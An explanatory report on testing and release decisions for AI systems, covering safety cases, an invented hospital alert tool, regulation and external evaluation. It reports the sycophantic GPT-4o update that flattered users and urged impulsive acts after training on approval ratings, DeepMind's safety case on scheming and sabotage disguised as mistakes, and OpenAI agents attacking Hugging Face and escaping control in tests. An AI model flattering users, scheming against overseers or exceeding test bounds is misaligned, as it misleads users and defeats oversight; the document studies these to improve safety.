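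The evidence file covers one exact version of the system. It contains the assumption register, the hazard list, every test result (including the bad ones), the trial reports and a note of any changes since the tests. It also lists open findings, which are unresolved problems. A nurse's remark that the alerts "feel late" belongs there even if nobody has measured the delay. Before release, someone has to fix each finding, limit the system's use so that the problem does no harm, or explain why the risk is acceptable.

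Some risk will remain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety engineers deal with it. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. British practice is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement.

For the hospital tool, the risk owner can work from the earlier fault tree. Of the 50 patients in every 1,000 who deteriorate, about four would go unnoticed with both the tool and routine checks, or about eight if wards are short-staffed. Without the tool, routine checks would miss 15. If nurses had the tool but stopped making routine checks, 14 would go unnoticed, almost as many as without the tool.

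The person who accepts this risk should be accountable for any harm and have the authority to refuse. At each hospital, that is probably the medical director. Release should require every signature, so that any one signatory can stop it. Otherwise, a person with doubts has to persuade colleagues who may already have promised customers a date.

Release with limits suits a system whose evidence covers only some of the intended users or places, if the company can enforce those limits. Delay makes sense when specific further work, such as a silent trial, could change the decision. The company should abandon the tool if its target is wrong and nobody can correct it. For example, a tool meant to predict which patients will deteriorate might use admission to intensive care as its target, but doctors might find that most patients who deteriorate are never admitted there and that the hospitals keep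 no better record of who got worse.

### A one-page decision for the hospital tool

The results below are invented. Hospitals 1 and 2 supplied the original records, and Hospital 3 is the one with the slow laboratory.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| System and request | Alert tool, version 1.4, for adults on general wards at ten hospitals |
| Outcome | Release with limits at Hospitals 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Delay at Hospital 3, and at Hospitals 7 to 10 until they finish silent trials |
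| Criteria met at the five hospitals | The tool caught 240 of 300 deteriorating patients (80%, and above 75% after allowing for chance). It mixed up no records in 7,500 cases. On-time routine checks fell by one percentage point in supervised use (limit: two). All 100 practice pages reached a second doctor in time |
| Criterion failed | At Hospital 3, the tool caught 26 of 43 deteriorating patients (60%; minimum 75%) |
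| Open findings | Nurses reached 92% of flagged patients within 15 minutes overall, but only 86% at night. Supervised use lasted six weeks, which may be too short to reveal a slow decline in routine checks |
| Residual risk | Four to eight patients in every 1,000 deteriorate unnoticed. On the tests alone, the mix-up rate could be as high as 1 in 2,500, or 40 in 100,000 patients. If the company was right to be 90% confident before testing that the rate is at most 1 in a million, the chance of any mix-up in the first 100,000 patients is at most about one in six |
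| Limits | Staff keep the old warning chart and do not use the score to decide who goes home. Each hospital adds a nurse at night until night responses reach 90% |
| Signatures | The medical director of each hospital, the company's chief executive and an independent validator |
| Who can stop it | Any signatory, or the head of nursing at the hospital concerned, without anyone else's agreement |
| Reopen the decision if | More than 5% of blood results arrive late on any shift; on-time checks drop by more than two points on any ward; the tool mixes up a record; a hospital changes its laboratory or record software; or the company retrains the model. Otherwise, review after six months |

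Most of the conditions for reopening the decision come from the last column of the assumption register. Each condition needs a default action, because otherwise the tool might keep running for weeks while people arrange a meeting. If a record is mixed up, the hospital would switch the tool off at once. If blood results start to arrive late, it could keep the tool running but show "no score" for the affected patients. Hospital 3 can ask for a new decision once its laboratory is faster and the tool has passed another silent trial there.

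### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update combined several changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main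 score, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin also pointed to unintended effects of the system message, the standing instructions that the model received.

OpenAI checked the combined model in four main ways:

- Standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness gave mostly good results.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for made-up facts and deception more to track progress.
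- Expert testers held conversations with the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no release test measured it. The company gave more weight to good test scores than to a few experts' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

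A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the new training score. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well on the test.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

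The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

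OpenAI has since added some tests, including an evaluation set on emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, from October 2025, introduced these new sets and compared an updated default model with the previous version. OpenAI's deployment simulations also search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. But the October results described a model that people were already using, so although they are evidence that OpenAI now tests for such problems, they do not show whether a bad result would stop a release.

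OpenAI also argued that tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. This is a reasonable defence for flattery, which the company could largely correct within days, but a weak one for irreversible harm. Robinson, a safety employee who left in autumn 2026, criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson said the time for trial and error was over, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

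### How a safety case works

The safety evidence for a complicated system can run to hundreds of documents, and reviewers may struggle to see how they fit together. A safety case organizes this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the first safety cases in 1965.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. One small part of the hospital tool's safety case might read:

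- **Claim:** nurses at the five hospitals still check patients without alerts promptly.
- **Evidence:** on-time checks fell from 94% to 93% during six weeks of supervised use.
- **Argument:** the trial wards are typical of the rest, and doctors and nurses agreed beforehand that a drop of up to two points was acceptable.
- **Assumption:** each ward keeps its current number of nurses.
- **Doubt:** the nurses knew that someone was timing them, and their habits may change after six weeks.

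The argument that connects evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for omitting it and placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. The company could answer this defeater by recording check times automatically for six months. It could also narrow the claim to the first six weeks, or ask the risk owner to accept the doubt as part of the residual risk. If it deleted the doubt, the case would look stronger, but the medical directors would know less about what they were signing.

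### What reviewers found missing from a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm in this way, a model must be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and must have a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked these abilities.

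*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The table lists the main gaps they found in the argument's structure, with the hospital tool's equivalent of each missing item.

| Missing from the published case | Why it matters | Hospital tool's equivalent |
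|---|---|---|
| A clear boundary for the system and its use | The model alone may be less dangerous than the model with tools, and "internal" use could mean DeepMind or all of Google | Version 1.4, adult general wards, five named hospitals |
| A definition of severe harm | Nobody can check a claim that a harm will not happen without knowing what counts | A patient deteriorates and nobody notices in time |
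| A numerical target for reducing risk | Without one, nobody can say how much evidence is enough | A mix-up rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| A structured record of hazards | Reviewers cannot tell whether the list is complete or which safeguard deals with which hazard | The hazard list, with a test for each entry |
| An assessment of residual risk | The decision-maker does not know what he or she is accepting | Four to eight unnoticed patients per 1,000 |
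| Triggers for reassessment | The case can stop being true without anyone noticing | Late blood results, retraining or new software |

DeepMind described three ways in which a model might sabotage code, research or decisions, but it did not rate their likelihood or severity in a structured way. It also limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. A trigger is especially important here because the case depends on the model lacking some abilities that developers are trying to build. For example, developers want agents to understand their own situation because that makes them more useful.

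The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code. The second example is weaker because the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both incidents were accidents, but they are still a problem for the theory, since a model that could pass off sabotage as an ordinary mistake might not need much stealth either.

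Reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards of a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may have kept some of the missing documents private. DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

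### How closely to follow older industries

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing a test before release is only part of the evidence. AI safety cases, they say, mostly begin once the model exists, and the argument is that the model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. They want the case to start with early decisions, such as what to include in the training data, and to continue until the developer retires the system.

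Engineers invented safety cases for systems with precise specifications, known ways of failing and designs that stay fixed after approval. Lee and colleagues emphasise how AI differs from these systems. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore propose types of argument suited to AI, including comparing a new system with the one already in use when nobody can define the right answer.

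Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, but they accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

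The two papers agree more than they first appear to. Lee and colleagues also want developers to start a case at the design stage and keep it up to date, and Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from engineering may not work for advanced AI. It is harder to decide how much credit a developer should get for a careful process, because training records explain far less about a language model's behaviour than design records explain about an engine's. But a good process can still reveal a missing test. A hazard log, for example, might have shown OpenAI that it lacked a test for sycophancy.

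The older methods mostly fit the hospital tool, because it has one purpose and does not change between reviews. For a general-purpose model, the company would need both those methods and newer kinds of evidence. Neither side has yet shown that its approach leads to fewer failures after release.

### Testing whether decision-makers understand

A signature on a safety case means little if the person signing does not understand it, and a language model can now write a polished safety case that nobody at the company has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a personal statement of what they understand and back it with evidence.

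Decision-makers would have to understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they face this choice rather than another. For each, they would show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge the reasoning, and say how it would need to change to support the decision. In one proposed exercise, they would try to find the logical flaw in a plausible computer-generated argument.

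They would also keep a list of what they do not understand, noting whether the decision depends on each item. A medical director does not need to know how the hospital tool calculates a score, but has to know what it does when a blood result is missing. The director could rely on an engineer's understanding of some other part, as long as the statement gives good reasons to trust it. If something about the case makes the director uneasy, the director looks for the cause and records a formal doubt if the unease remains. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to investigate its testers' feeling that the model was slightly off.

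The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and found that it could produce sensible statements and tests. Nobody has yet taken the tests, so it is unknown whether they would distinguish good decision-makers from bad ones. Understanding may also not be enough, since OpenAI knew that its testers' views conflicted with its scores and still made the wrong choice.

### Independent validation

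Independent validation means that people who did not build the system and do not gain from its release check the evidence. The simplest arrangement is a separate team inside the company, which bank supervisors have long encouraged for financial models. An internal team can see the code and talk to everyone, but it shares an employer with the developers and may share a boss. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* says that OpenAI reorganised in 2026 and placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. This could help safety staff influence research earlier, but it also means their objections go first to people responsible for producing new models.

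*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, proposed a more formal internal audit. Auditors define the scope, map the people and systems involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the risks before the company decides whether to release it. Each stage produces documents, so managers and later auditors can follow the audit. The auditors are employees, so the audit works only if managers are willing to hear bad news.

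Outside evaluators are more independent than internal teams but usually have less access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that internal teams usually assess a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and that outsiders add to that work where appropriate. Some developers also let government institutes test their models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of external assessment. Outside laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model, specialists try it on tasks from their own field, or reviewers examine OpenAI's methods. OpenAI chose a review of its methods for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, because repeating its expensive experiments would have been impractical. The reviewers studied how OpenAI had tried to make the model as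 dangerous as possible. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

OpenAI offers to pay outside assessors and states that payment never depends on the result. But the assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also records an arrangement in which evaluators could publish after a company review, with possible redactions.

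OpenAI says these reviews are for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and assessors do need confidential material. But readers cannot tell whether a company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result. A contract could allow cuts only for security, trade secrets and factual errors, and require the published report to state if the company made any.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced the first phase of the programme, which involved assessors from four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought it fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to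 employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The arrangement goes further than testing a finished model from outside, but an assessor who can speak only to approved people is less likely to hear about a problem that managers have missed or would prefer to keep quiet.

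### Commercial pressure and shorter tests

Testing delays income and gives competitors time to catch up. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days to evaluate its newer o3 model. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

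The reply is partly right, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But outside testers have complained of the same lack of time more recently. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some reported having days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it. Suppose that one run of an agent's task takes ten hours and the connection allows 20 runs at a time. Putting an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate would require 300 runs without a failure, which would take 150 hours, or more than six days. Automation cannot shorten that time unless the developer raises the limit on use.

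In the memo announcing the 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI's management said that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly". Shorter cycles do not prove that any particular test was inadequate, and smaller, more frequent updates may each need less testing. However, OpenAI had expected the update that introduced sycophancy to be fairly subtle.

Outside evaluators are in a weak position to ask for more time because developers usually give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Employees can face pressure too. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three people whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say it punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it dismissed them for mishandling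 sensitive information. In November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the race to lead in AI above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). These accusations come from one side of a dispute and do not establish how any particular release decision was made.

A company can make its reviews harder to rush by agreeing on the minimum number of test runs and the evaluators' access before it announces a release date. For the hospital tool, the contract could state that each hospital's start date moves back automatically if its silent trial is late. For advanced models, even an unrushed review just before release may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal testing. The attack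 on Hugging Face began in a test. Developers of advanced models therefore need to make a decision similar to the release decision, with its own criteria and signatures, before they first run a model with access to tools.

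## What laws, regulators and standards ask for before release

So far, the makers of the hospital tool have set their own rules for testing and release. Laws can compel some of this work, while official guidance and standards only recommend it. Which of them matter depends on what the system does, where the company sells it and how capable the underlying model is. The table compares the main ones as of early December 2026.

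| Regime | What it covers | What the company tests, and against what | Who checks | If the company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and in sensitive uses such as hiring | Performance and risks, against limits the company sets in advance | The company for most sensitive uses; an outside body for many products | Fines, once the duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
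| EU AI Act, most advanced models | General-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm | Serious risks, against levels the developer defines | The developer, sometimes outside evaluators, and the European Commission | Fines, since August 2026 |
| US medical device clearance | Software that counts as a medical device | Safety and effectiveness, against a similar device already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration | The company may not sell the device |
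| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Statistical and conventional AI models, mainly at large banks | Performance in the intended use, against the bank's own limits | Experts whom the bank chooses | No penalty for ignoring the guidance itself |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI system | Whatever measures the organisation selects | The organisation | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want a certificate | The organisation's process for managing AI | Certification auditors | No certificate |
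| US government testing | Advanced models whose developers agree to it | Security risks, including a classified test of hacking ability | Government agencies | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with very large amounts of computing | Catastrophic risks, against the developer's published framework | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

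Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to turning the steps described so far into law. As the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out, a company with a high-risk system must:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards where appropriate for those it cannot remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training.
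4. Make sure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable.
5. Test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".
6. Repeat the process throughout the system's life, using data from real use.

Misuse does not have to be malicious. The company that makes the hospital tool does not intend doctors to use the score to decide who can go home, but some can be expected to when the ward is full. The company would have to assess that risk even if its manual forbade the practice.

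The duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, the company could not hire more night nurses for a hospital, but it could design the tool so that nurses on a short-staffed ward do not assume a patient is well because no alert has appeared.

The fifth duty resembles fixing acceptance criteria before testing, but Article 9 sets no numerical thresholds. The company chooses them. They must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the article does not specify how certain the company must be that the system meets them. If the company required its tool to catch 75% of deteriorating patients, it could cite a test in which the tool caught 40 out of 50, although the true rate might be as low as 69%. Official technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail, but they are late.

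### When the EU's duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made it law, with effect from 27 July 2026. The lawmakers explained that delays to the standards and to national systems for checking compliance had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

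The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital tool would probably fall under the later date, because EU law treats most software that informs medical decisions as a medical device. The EU's law on medical devices already applies.

Under the final text that the European Union published, a system already on sale when the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to release before the deadline and then describe later changes as minor. Retraining is a difficult case, because a retrained medical tool may fail on different patients and need new tests even if a lawyer could argue that its design is the same.

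Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have banned the release of AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that sells an image generator in the EU therefore has to find out before release whether people can easily make it produce such images.

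### Who checks a high-risk system

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in the version that predates the July amendments, makers assess their own compliance for most sensitive uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring, without an outside body. The maker of a system that identifies people by their faces or other physical traits can do the same only if it has fully applied the official standards. The outside bodies that already inspect medical devices would also check that those devices meet the AI requirements.

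The maker of a hiring system can choose the thresholds, run the tests and declare that the system has passed. The Commission may extend outside checks to more systems, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified inspectors. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes the company specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

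### Clearance of medical devices in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably regulate the company's tool as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, but only if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. A nurse cannot easily do that with a risk score from a model trained on thousands of records.

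Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is about as safe and effective. The FDA reviews the evidence and can refuse clearance, which makes its check stronger than self-assessment. But the manufacturer can often use stored records or images as evidence, without running a prospective study in which staff use the device on new patients.

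Stored records from eight new hospitals would show whether the hospital tool still catches 75% of deteriorating patients, but not whether nurses postpone their routine checks. Comparing a new tool with an older one can also let a flaw through. If the older tool's makers measured deterioration by transfers to intensive care, the new tool could match its performance and repeat its mistake.

The FDA asks for more in some cases. A device unlike any already on sale needs a different review, and the riskiest devices usually need clinical trials. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model can ask the FDA to approve a plan in advance, including the tests that each new version must pass. This helps keep the evidence current as the model changes, as long as the planned tests cover the right hazards.

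### Voluntary frameworks and certificates

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for risk and how the organisation will handle it.
- **Map:** describe the system's purpose, users and setting, and record assumptions about them.
- **Measure:** test the system under conditions like those of real use, and involve people who did not build it.
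- **Manage:** decide whether to go ahead, and deal with the most important risks first.

A team could organise nearly all of the hospital tool's evidence under these headings. NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, also published two AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from a general risk standard. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. An auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 but not ISO/IEC 23894.

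The certificate covers the organisation, not any one product. A company could set a poor target for its tool, follow its own procedures perfectly and still pass the audit. A hospital should treat a certificate as evidence that the company has a process for finding risks, but still ask for the test results. Hospitals can also give voluntary standards some legal force by writing them into a contract.

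### US guidance for banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades to set prices, approve loans and detect fraud, and their supervisors wrote guidance on the risks long before AI laws existed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the best-known version, SR 11-7, in 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The full text is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

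Under the new guidance, a model is riskier if it depends on more assumptions or on more critical ones. Banks should also consider risk across all their models, because several may rely on the same assumption. Suppose a bank's mortgage, credit-card and business-loan models all assume that unemployment will stay below 6%. If it reaches 9%, all three could fail together, even if each passed its own tests.

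Validation generally takes place before a model's first use. At that stage, validators mainly examine whether the design makes sense, including its assumptions and choice of data, and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Monitoring then continues while the model is in use. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the agencies recommend telling the people involved about its limitations and adding controls, such as restrictions on its use.

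The agencies also keep the older idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism by people with the expertise to find a problem, the independence to be objective and the influence to get it fixed. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem with the GPT-4o update but didn't have the influence to stop its release.

Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the seller keeps the code and data secret. They can compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, as University of Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model.

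SR 26-2 is narrower and more flexible than the guidance it replaced.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are excluded |
| Harm considered | Adverse consequences in general | Adverse financial consequences |
| How often to review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
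| Independence of validators | Some independence from developers and users | Rigour matters more than where validators sit in the organisation |
| Main audience | Banks using models, in proportion to their size and complexity | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

SR 26-2 differs most from the 2011 guidance in how supervisors treat a bank that ignores it. Neither document is law, but examiners could criticise a bank for falling short of the 2011 guidance, whereas SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, but by then the model may already have done damage.

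The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, because the agencies consider them new and rapidly changing. It covers a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not an agent that reads the application and writes to the customer. Banks are still responsible for choosing suitable controls for the excluded systems. The OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The exclusion is understandable, since methods for validating a credit score do not transfer easily to an agent, but it leaves banks with less guidance on generative AI and agents, which they understand less well than conventional models.

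### Rules for the most advanced models

The EU regulates the most advanced general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its large-scale risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on how to comply.

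Under that code, published in July 2025, a developer decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, evaluates the model and reports to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. It must consider four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers are also supposed to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Developers set their own limits, as they do for high-risk systems, but under the code they also give a regulator their reasoning.

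The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office strong powers over some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council allow inspectors to enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The office can order a company to provide access to a system, and can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. The outside assessors OpenAI invited in November have far less access.

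The US government relies mainly on cooperation. On 5 May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The centre already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in 2024 and since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

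In June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a second voluntary scheme. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how it works. Security agencies design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners". Some outside evaluators have reported getting only a few days. In the full 30 days, testers doing 20 ten-hour runs at a time, as in the earlier example, could complete 1,440 runs. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.2%.

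The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends adding assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they do not depend on AI developers for money.

Outsiders cannot judge the White House's voluntary AI testing framework for themselves. The White House completed it on 3 August without disclosing the document, its measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. But it could still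 publish who makes the decision, how developers can challenge it and how many models have crossed the threshold.

The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also become less independent. In October, the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

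The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute. It has since dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). An evaluator that depends on voluntary access can lose it if the developer or the developer's government decides against sharing.

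California's SB 53, a binding law that took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require a model to pass any particular test, but it forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework.

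### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about over 80 cases of losing control of its agents in tests, but had made only 27 of them public.

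According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

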